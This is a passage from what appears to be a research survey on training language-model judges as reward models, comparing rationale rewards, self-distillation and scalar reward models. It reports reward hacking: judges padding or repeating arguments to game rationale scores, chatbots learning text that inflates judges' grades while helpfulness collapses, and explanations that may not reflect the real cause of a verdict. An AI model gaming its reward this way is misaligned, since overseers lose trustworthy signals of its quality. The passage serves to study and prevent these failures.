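Binghai Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with their 30-billion-parameter judges. On Arena-Hard v2's creative writing requests, the model scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge that was also rewarded for its reasons. They suggest that creative requests often contain constraints, such as required elements or word limits, that a superficial judge overlooks. On the other difficult requests, the two trained models scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, with overlapping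 confidence intervals.

Lai and colleagues make the strongest claim about the importance of reasons. They compared the untrained Qwen3-14B with the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. The two were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but 40.0% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 59.0% of the other judge's had flawed rationales. A chatbot trained with Qwen as the judge improved steadily, while one trained with the other judge earned higher rewards as its performance on independent tests collapsed.

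Across all the paper's judges, the trained chatbot's average performance had a correlation of 0.366 with the judge's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, and 0.947 with the share of pairs on which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right. The difference depends largely on the one judge whose chatbot collapsed. For the other six, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations work out at 0.81 and 0.90 respectively. Six judges are too few to say that the second measure is the better predictor.

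In one of the same six cases, outcome-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's share of flawed rationales from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the chatbot trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 reached with the untrained judge. With *R-Align*, which gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and another model accepts the rationale, the chatbot reached 61.7. Rewarding sound rationales helped here, but worse rationales alone did not make the judge less useful for training the chatbot.

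### Exploiting the rationale reward

A program that compares two letters is hard to exploit. Rewarding reasons requires a language model to compare texts, and judges have already learned to exploit this kind of reward, as Think-J did with its margin reward.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues first scored rationales by recall alone. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, since each one had some chance of matching a human argument and none lowered the score. Its reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell. F1 fixes this by including precision, so irrelevant criticisms lower the score.

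In longer training runs, the judge learned to exploit F1 as well. It repeated the same criticism many times, its outputs became extremely long, and its rationale reward kept rising while its verdicts became less accurate. The team then told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. This blocks the repetition but leaves the underlying problem that a trained model, rather than a fixed rule, decides whether two arguments match.

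The AP reward may be open to the same kind of padding. Adding a reason to the end of a list leaves AP unchanged if the reason matches nothing and raises it if the reason matches a human point. In the example above, a sixth reason that matched a third human point would raise AP from 0.42 to 0.54. Binghai Wang and colleagues limited the list to five reasons during testing but not during training. They do not report that their judge padded its lists, but the formula leaves room for it.

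When they rewarded the reasons and ignored the verdict, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own rationale. As in outcome-only training, the part of the output that earned no reward got worse. Multiplying the two rewards prevents a judge from earning one without the other, but it doesn't check that the verdict follows from the reasons. A judge could list the matching faults and still choose the winner on other grounds.

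### The return of human-written reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues need a human explanation for every training pair, and rule-based training was meant to avoid that reliance on people. They point out that annotators label more carefully when they have to explain their preferences, so the explanations are partly a by-product of good labelling. But the synthetic pairs used for J1 have no human explanations, and most existing preference datasets contain only labels.

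MetaRM reduces the number of explanations needed, but it relies on a learned reward. The rationale bonus slows training moderately. Each step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the 32-billion-parameter one when the scoring ran while the judge was still writing. Using an outside model to compare the arguments also costs money.

Lai and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference explanations for data that has only labels. This removes the need for human writers, but the judge then learns to match Gemini's explanation of why a label is right. If the label is wrong, Gemini will still write an argument for it.

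### Learning from reasons without scoring them

Hong and colleagues use human explanations without turning them into a reward. Their method, self-distillation, trains a model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself:

1. The judge writes a rollout about a pair without seeing the annotator's explanation, which is one or two sentences long.
2. The same model reads that rollout again with the explanation added to its prompt. At each position in the text, it gives the probabilities of the possible next words.
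3. Training moves the judge's own probabilities towards those of the informed copy.

GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, but this method gives separate guidance at each position. Hong and colleagues expected this to help most on subjective questions, where the judge's choice of criteria matters a lot. In a sample of 102 rollouts, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between the judge and its informed copy.

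They also found that not every position was equally useful. To sort them, they compute the entropy *H* of the next-word probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain and high when it is considering many words. The entropy shift at a position is

ΔH = H(without the explanation) − H(with the explanation)

A positive shift means that the annotator's explanation made the model more certain, and a negative shift means that it made the model less certain. In one positive case, the judge was evaluating an explanation of computer code, and its probability was spread over several criteria. The annotator had written that the better answer "correctly includes" something, and the informed copy put 97% of its probability on "Correctness". In a negative case, the judge was evaluating a story and put 83% of its probability on "Originality" as the next criterion. The annotator had stressed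 verifiable facts, and the informed copy spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues argue that the first kind of position teaches the judge to memorise a particular word, while the second keeps several suitable criteria open. They therefore ignore the 70% of positions with the highest shift and train on the rest. (The "position" in the paper's title is a place in the judge's text and has nothing to do with the order of the answers.)

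The table shows accuracy for judges with 30 billion parameters. The outcome-only judge was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Test | Outcome-only | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
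| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Without the selection, self-distillation was no better overall than outcome-only training at this size. It did better on chat, factuality and focus (staying on topic) but worse on mathematics and safety. This fits the idea that explanations help a judge choose criteria, while the verdict reward is better at teaching it to apply a clear criterion.

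Selecting which positions to ignore added 2.3 points, but ignoring 70% of them was also the best of the four settings shown on these same two benchmarks. If Hong and colleagues chose 70% for that reason, the gain is somewhat overstated. Ignoring a random 70% gave an average of 79.6%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on fewer positions.

Each judge picked a winner from eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference texts. The outcome-only judge's picks beat the reference texts 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the judge trained on selected positions. The researchers did not use the judges to train another model.

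Self-distillation doesn't reward the judge for padding its arguments, because no score counts them. But the informed copy usually knows which answer won before it starts reasoning, so the judge learns to write as if explaining a known result and could learn to assert faults it has not found. Hong and colleagues mention hallucination as a known limitation of self-distillation. They measured the accuracy of verdicts and the variety of criteria, but not whether the stated reasons were true.

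### Are human reasons the right standard?

Several good reasons can support the same verdict on a pair of answers. Suppose an annotator makes two main arguments against an answer. A judge that gives only one of them has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, so it earns the bonus. A judge that gives the same argument and two other valid ones that the annotator overlooked has a precision of only 0.33 and an F1 score of 0.4, so it gets no bonus even though its rationale is more thorough.

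Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their check could reject valid alternatives, but consider this mostly a theoretical problem. They note that the strongest models rarely fail it, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. However, another of the strongest models wrote the references, which makes the argument less convincing. Similar models could agree because they share habits.

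Binghai Wang and colleagues found that the best of 19 leading models recovered only about 40% of the points human annotators listed, and concluded that models are far from human judgment. But they do not report how well one annotator's list matches another's, so 40% could be a poor result or close to what a second careful person would achieve.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, drop the human reference and ask whether the rationale supports the verdict. Their method, DeCert, scores three qualities from 0 to 1:

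- Soundness measures whether the evidence for each claim is real and the conclusions follow from it. A conclusion that rests on a false claim counts as unsupported.
- Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers the rationale addresses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims, weighted by importance, favour the answer that the judge chose.

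Overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. The third score checks whether the verdict follows from the reasons, which the multiplied reward does not do.

DeCert trains offline, with imitation followed by DPO. For each pair, two models write eight judgments in total. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, the judge learns to prefer the best right one. If all are right, it learns to prefer the best rationale to the worst, provided the gap is large enough. The table compares this with training on verdicts alone, using the same source data:

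| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

All four gains are about three or four points. DeCert's judge also agreed more with human reasons, even though it had never trained on them. Its agreement score, which is based on average precision, rose from 0.206 to 0.262. This suggests that checking evidence favours some of the same rationales as matching human reasons does.

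Human and model opinion still play a part after the human explanations are removed. A language model wrote DeCert's criteria, with fixed weights such as 40% for correctness in code and 15% for clarity. Models also extract the claims, check them and list the important differences. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well models detect faulty reasoning and found that their ranking depended on the task, so a checker that works well for one kind of flaw may be poor at another.

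Even a true and complete rationale may not be the reason for the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers, then wrote explanations that didn't mention them. A judge could likewise choose an answer because it is longer, then find real faults in the shorter one. Every reward described here would give that rationale full credit if the verdict was right.

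Sun and colleagues tested part of this by changing an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. A rationale that depends on the evidence should change too. DeCert raised the share of rationales whose assessment changed from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. This shows that the judges' reasons depended more on the content of the answers. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that those reasons produced the verdicts.

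## How far the gains carry

Most of the evidence for rule-trained judges is their accuracy on labelled pairs. A developer who wants to use a judge as a reward also needs to know whether the gains extend to kinds of answers missing from its training, and whether its verdicts stay reliable while another model learns from them.

### J1 before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues built J1 on two instruction-following models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their scores from July 2025 show how far each judge moved from its starting point:

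| Benchmark | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 42.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2% | 48.3% | 52.2% | 69.3% |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose by several points. The exception is PPE Preference at the larger size, where the gain was about 40 of 10,200 pairs and could easily be chance. The same judge gained 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, which tests whether a judge picks the correct answer rather than the one people preferred. Its largest gain there was in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%, and almost a quarter of J1's training pairs also came from mathematics.

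This may not mean that the training teaches a judge to recognise correct answers but not likeable ones. The smaller judge improved about equally on both halves of PPE, and the larger model had little room to improve on PPE Preference, which relies on noisy votes from a public website. The best PPE Preference score in the paper is 68.3%, only 2.4 points above the larger model before training. On PPE Correctness, that gap was 10.8 points.

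General training in reasoning can produce some of the same gains. DeepSeek released versions of the two Llama models trained to imitate 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with no special training in judging. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 71.1% on PPE Correctness and 80.8% on RM-Bench, achieving about three quarters of J1's gain on the first and six sevenths on the second. But it stayed close to the untrained model on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, at 46.0% and 54.6%. Those two benchmarks require the right verdict in both orders, so training on judgments may have helped there partly by reducing position bias.

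Whitehouse and colleagues also report that J1 beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers. They cite RewardBench, where J1 leads by 90.1% to 83.6% on hard chat questions and by 91.9% to 86.4% on safety. The claim fails on PPE Preference, which also lacks checkable answers and where DeepSeek-R1 leads by 68.0% to 66.3%.

RewardBench was also used to choose which version of each judge to report, which biases J1's score upwards. The bias is probably small. With about 3,000 pairs, chance moves a score of 86% by roughly 0.6 points, so picking the best of ten equally good versions would add about one point, compared with J1's gain of 16 points.

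### Do the gains favour checkable answers?

If judges mainly learned from verdict rewards to check facts and arithmetic, their accuracy should improve most in RewardBench's reasoning category. The table shows accuracy before and after training for J1 and Think-J. The Think-J results by category come from Huang and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
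| J1, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 → 92.9 | 46.1 → 80.3 | 64.4 → 85.6 | 74.7 → 83.9 |
| J1, Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9 → 96.1 | 77.4 → 90.1 | 77.6 → 91.9 | 89.6 → 94.9 |
| Think-J, Llama-3-8B | 90.4 → 93.9 | 44.7 → 74.3 | 76.5 → 90.3 | 63.4 → 77.8 |
| Think-J, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.4 → 96.1 | 56.9 → 78.6 | 81.0 → 85.9 | 77.3 → 80.4 |
| Think-J, Qwen2.5-32B | 96.2 → 96.7 | 74.0 → 83.2 | 88.7 → 90.1 | 86.9 → 92.0 |

Hard chat shows the largest gain in four of the five rows and safety does in the fifth; reasoning never does. The gains depend more on where the starting models were weak than on how easily answers can be checked. Scores on ordinary chat hardly changed because the models were already right more than 90% of the time.

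J1's large gain on hard chat may come largely from its training pairs. Many of the worse answers in that category respond to an instruction similar to the user's but not the same, and most of J1's synthetic pairs were made the same way. EvalPlanner, which was trained offline on the same pairs, scored even higher on hard chat at the smaller size, with 84.0%. This suggests that the data contributed more to the gain than the training algorithm did.

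Newer tests show a different pattern. In 2026, Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested two judges from spring 2025, RM-R1 and the one from *Reward Reasoning Model*, on seven test sets. Both judges started from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and were then trained with verdict rewards. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 66.7% |
| RM-R1 | 57.6% | 70.4% |
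| Reward Reasoning Model | 59.0% | 70.1% |

The training helped at both sizes, but less at the larger one. Much of the larger judges' gain came from RewardBench 2, where their scores rose from 61.5% to about 73%. Without RewardBench 2, their average gains shrink from 3.7 and 3.4 points to 2.4 and 2.0.

Three of the seven test sets concern the quality of writing. On one, LitBench, RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters improved from 62.1% to 69.3%. On the other two it fell slightly, from 61.2% to 59.9% and from 63.9% to 63.7%, and the other judge also scored lower on both after training. Writing quality is among the hardest things in these benchmarks to check against a correct answer, so these results are better evidence than RewardBench that the gains are weaker for questions of taste.

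The source of the labels probably matters too. Think-J trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on human preferences, and its agreement with people on the Auto-J test set rose from 59.6% to 75.8%. J1 used synthetic pairs, and at a comparable level of ability its judge's agreement with human votes hardly improved. The tests and starting models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

All of these scores go out of date quickly. J1 reached 60.0% on JudgeBench in 2025, and by 2026 an outcome-only judge that Binghai Wang and colleagues built on a newer model had reached 75.7%.

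### Scalar reward models are still competitive

A judge that writes hundreds of tokens should clearly beat a scalar reward model to justify the extra computation. Huang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, training a Bradley-Terry classifier and Think-J from the same starting models on the same data, HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
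|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, classifier | 88.6% | 73.9% | 81.2% | 91.8% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Think-J | 93.9% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, classifier | 95.0% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-J | 96.1% | 78.6% | 85.9% | 80.4% | 85.3% |

With Llama, Think-J and the classifier tie overall, but the classifier scores 14 points higher on reasoning, where a judge that writes out its reasoning should have the advantage. With Qwen, Think-J scores 8 points higher overall and 19 points higher on reasoning. Huang and colleagues report whichever of their two training methods, offline or online, did better, which slightly favours Think-J.

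Oddly, the same data produced a classifier that is right on 91.8% of the reasoning pairs with one starting model but only 61.4% with Qwen, which scored 77.3% before any training. A possible explanation is that RewardBench's mathematics pairs set solutions written by people against faulty ones written by a language model, so a classifier could do very well or very badly by reacting to the writer's style. If so, the two scores are weak evidence about reasoning, and so is the gap between the classifier and the judge.

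The PPE results in Whitehouse and colleagues' paper include a second comparison, between two DeepSeek models, the judge DeepSeek-GRM and a scalar model. Both have 27 billion parameters and used 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar model scored 67.5% and the judge 62.2%. Sampling the judge 32 times, with another model helping to combine the votes, raised its score to 65.2%, still below the scalar model's score from a single pass.

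J1 does better against that scalar model, and its 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6% overall. Its lead comes entirely from PPE Correctness, where it scored 72.9% to the scalar model's 66.7%. On human votes, the smaller scalar model was ahead, 68.3% to 66.3%. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8% and a scalar model called Armo scored 60.9%, but Armo used a million preference pairs and J1 only 22,000.

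In Zongqi Wang and colleagues' tests, scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%. The two outcome-trained judges with 7 billion parameters scored at least six points below all of them. Judges with 32 billion parameters scored about 70%, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter scalar models. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges gain more from size than scalar models do, since a scalar model with 70 billion parameters reached only 71.8%. But the scalar models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so they differ in more than size.

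Scalar models therefore remain a reasonable choice at small sizes and for predicting human taste. The case for a judge is stronger when the model is large and the answers have checkable content.

### Training a chatbot against a judge

A model in training keeps producing new answers, unlike the fixed set in a benchmark, so even rare mistakes by the judge can matter if the model learns to give answers that trigger them. Huang and colleagues did not test this with Think-J because their judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

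Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a controlled study in which one large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, acted as the "gold standard". It stood in for the people whose preferences a developer really wants to satisfy, and unlike people it could grade every stage of training. The study had four steps:

1. The gold standard scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
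2. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, all from the Qwen3 family, to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score at once. Others reasoned first.
3. They trained chatbots with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using a small judge's scores as the reward.
4. The gold standard graded the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The reasoning judges first imitated the gold standard's written reasoning and then trained on a rule. If the gold standard gave a score *s* and the judge gave *ŝ*, the reward was

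1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81

or −1 if the judge gave no valid score. A score that is off by 3 earns 0.89, and only the largest possible error earns 0. Most of the benefit of this second stage came from better formatting. The share of malformed outputs fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues also trained judges on the rule alone, without imitation, the approach closest to J1's. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the gold standard and what happened to the chatbots. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

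| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's view of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Worse late in training |
| Score only, 14B, with criteria from the gold standard | 89.7 | Worse late in training |
| Reasoning, rule only, 4B | 85.1 | Never high |
| Reasoning, rule only, 8B | 86.0 | Never high |
| Reasoning, imitation then rule, 4B | 85.9 | Very high |
| Reasoning, imitation then rule, 8B | 89.3 | Very high |

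A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict how chatbots trained with it would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge with extra criteria had the highest agreement, yet chatbots trained with it still went wrong. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement but produced opposite results. In every case, the chatbots earned nearly the maximum reward from the judge used to train them, so a developer watching only that reward would have seen no difference.

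A larger score-only judge delayed the decline and raised the peak before it, but did not prevent the decline. Neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The high grades in the last two rows were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B chatbot trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The chatbot was no longer helping users and had learned to consistently write text that leads judge models to give undeserved high scores. Adding a warning about this behaviour to the gold standard's prompt did not stop it from giving such scores.

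The same chatbot also received inflated scores from a judge in another model family. With GPT-4.1 as the grader on Arena-Hard v2, it scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%. Another Llama chatbot, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Chatbots trained from two Qwen models did not score as high, so the result depends on the starting model.

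By imitating the gold standard's reasoning, the small judges presumably picked up many of its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A chatbot that learned to exploit one of these judges would then have learned to exploit the gold standard too. Chatbots trained with the rule-only judges also exploited their judges, but the gold standard could detect this, probably because it did not share those judges' flaws.

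These results also cast doubt on shorter tests. Grades from the gold standard rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps, then jumped. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that rationale-trained judges did better than outcome-only ones, but they trained the chatbots for only 100 steps and had other language models grade them. This is not evidence that the chatbots were exploiting anything, but a test that short could miss behaviour that appears later.

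### Better results in mathematics

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues report a much more favourable outcome, mainly in mathematics, where an answer key provides an independent check on the trained model. They used J1's method to train a 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-32B, on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the small model it would later teach. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled 18,774 of those answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge received a reward of 1 for each label it matched.

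The small model then trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program cannot check. This training used the judge's verdicts as the reward, with no answer key. The table shows the model's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions and on a set of physics problems, which were not part of this training.

| Source of the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
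| Best scalar model for mathematics, 7B | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted as a judge | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted as a judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted as a judge | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with J1's method | 43.4% | 18.8% |

Judges that reason did better than scalar models here. Size is not the only reason, since a prompted judge with 1.7 billion parameters beat scalar models with 7 and 8 billion. The trained judge also did better than a rule-based checker that had the correct answers. On these problems, the checker raised the small model's accuracy only to 35.7%, presumably because it often failed to recognise correct answers written in another form. On problems with easily checked answers, the gap was much smaller, with 39.6% accuracy using the checker and 41.2% using the trained judge, which saw no answer key.

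Most of the improvement came from using a large reasoning model as the judge, even without training it. Prompting Qwen3-32B raised the small model's accuracy by 6.7 points, and training the judge added another 1.5 points. Almost all of that additional gain came from one competition, HMMT24, where the score rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. The average across the other four competitions was 45.7% with the prompted judge and 45.9% with the trained one. The physics result is better evidence for training the judge, but it also comes from a single comparison.

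The judge improved far more than the model it was used to train. The judge's accuracy on held-out answers rose from 70.3% to 81.1%. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the model gained less partly because, even with an accurate judge, a problem provides no training signal when the model's attempts are all right or all wrong.

Training the judge helped only under certain conditions. When the judge was trained on another model's answers instead of the small model's own, the small model scored 41.1% or 40.4%, depending on the other model, slightly worse than with no judge training. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers, its accuracy barely moved, from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the score of the model trained with it fell from 38.8% to 37.8%. They conclude that the judge should be much stronger than the model it is used to train and should be trained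 on that model's answers. They did not design J1's original pairs to meet either condition, because they made the pairs before anyone had chosen a model to train with the judge.

The paper also presents RLLM as a method for open-ended tasks, but its experiments on those tasks did not use a judge trained with rule-based rewards. Instead, Qwen3-1.7B was simply prompted to compare its own answers. The model trained on these judgments won 8.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's difficult requests, while the one trained with the strongest scalar model won 6.0%. On creative writing, a model trained with another scalar model did slightly better, winning 15.8% of comparisons against 14.7%. One caption attributes these results to the trained 32-billion-parameter judge, but the text and detailed results make clear that training a judge for open-ended tasks is future work.

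The two studies are compatible. In the mathematics experiments, the judge was about 19 times the size of the model it trained, and producing a correct answer was probably easier than fooling the judge. Liu and colleagues' judges were at most 3.5 times the size of the chatbots they trained, and there was no answer key for checking the chatbots' answers. The success in mathematics therefore provides little evidence about advice or creative writing.

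### Accuracy and usefulness can diverge

If agreement with a gold standard doesn't predict how useful a judge is as a reward, one possible factor is how finely the judge distinguishes between answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied this with medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). Their judges were prompted models without rule-based training. For each question, the judge checked an answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total became the reward.

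The judge marked each criterion as true or false in one version and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. Suppose two explanations of a drug's side effects both mention nausea, one clearly and one in passing. True-or-false marking would give both the same credit, while the 0-to-10 scale could give them a 9 and a 6. Finer ratings can therefore give GRPO a training signal when true-or-false marks are identical.

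Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject. They also led to better trained models in 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 23% of the time, so the overall result is weak. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, ratings led to better trained models in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that judge's decisions less accurate in all four settings that Zhang and colleagues measured.

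The trained models' scores mostly differed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores came from another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the three models whose majority vote defined accuracy. The study therefore shows that scores and accuracy can diverge, but not how much they would diverge if people did the grading.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge explained its verdict before or after giving it. Giving the verdict first produced the best trained models in 12 of 16 settings, most clearly with the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge's own explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict. For a rule-trained judge, explaining first makes sense, because the reward can improve the reasoning only if the verdict depends on it.

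A judge can also improve answers without being used to train another model. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose the best of several answers, and the gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision based on a judge's feedback improved the average score in all eight settings. Using a judge to guide an answer while it was still incomplete was less reliable, and in the worst case it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions from 55.1 to 40.5.

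Using a judge to choose among finished answers is safer than using it to train a model, because the model has no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. These gains still overstate what a judge could do without a list of criteria, because the judges saw the same criteria that the final grader used. Nobody would have written such a list for an ordinary request.

### Blind spots carry over to new questions

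A judge's errors can also spread when the model does nothing that looks like a deliberate exploit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) studied what models learn from their judges and carry over to questions outside the training set. In 814 training runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered short factual questions from memory. A model earned 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

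Models memorised which wrong answers their judges rewarded on individual training questions, and this mostly did not carry over to new questions. When a model answered a training question wrongly, the judge that had trained it was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to reward the answer. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Correct knowledge did not carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained one using a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers per question and say "I don't know" on the questions where the answers disagreed most. A model trained with the answer key did no better than this rule. One trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did 0.3 points better, which could be chance. They estimate that the judge's knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

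Doubts about a type of question did carry over. Judges in the study tended to be less confident in answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Yue and Vance had made the judges strict so that models would learn to express uncertainty. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated above 98% likely to be correct, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

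The training questions included 12 former capitals that Llama knew, and this judge rejected 11 of its correct answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

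To establish the cause, they copied a judge's decisions and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former capitals. In a less strict setting, where the copied judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the judge accepted all 12 training answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Those 12 questions were 1.6% of the 750 used in training. Two judges could differ by that much on a benchmark without anyone noticing, and one of them could still train a model to refuse most questions in a category.

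Overall accuracy and the number of refusals did not reveal the loss, because the models refused fewer questions of other kinds. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% or 95% of the category, depending on the model, because the judges shared the same bias. Models sometimes distinguished between categories more sharply than their judges did. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

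These judges were prompted models that gave a probability, so Yue and Vance's results are not direct evidence about rule-trained judges. Still, the verdict reward corrects a judge's doubt about a kind of question only if the training pairs include that kind, and an average over all pairs can hide the problem. Yue and Vance recommend checking for this before training by having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. They have not established whether such blind spots spread in the same way through longer, open-ended answers.

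The models did not need a judge for this task. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving an answer if at least 20 of its 32 samples drawn before training agreed on it, and for saying "I don't know" otherwise. This worked about as well as using the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points, and the models refused only about one in ten of the former capitals they knew. On one dataset, however, Qwen was often confidently wrong and scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 fixed this, but finding the right threshold took a small set of labelled answers.
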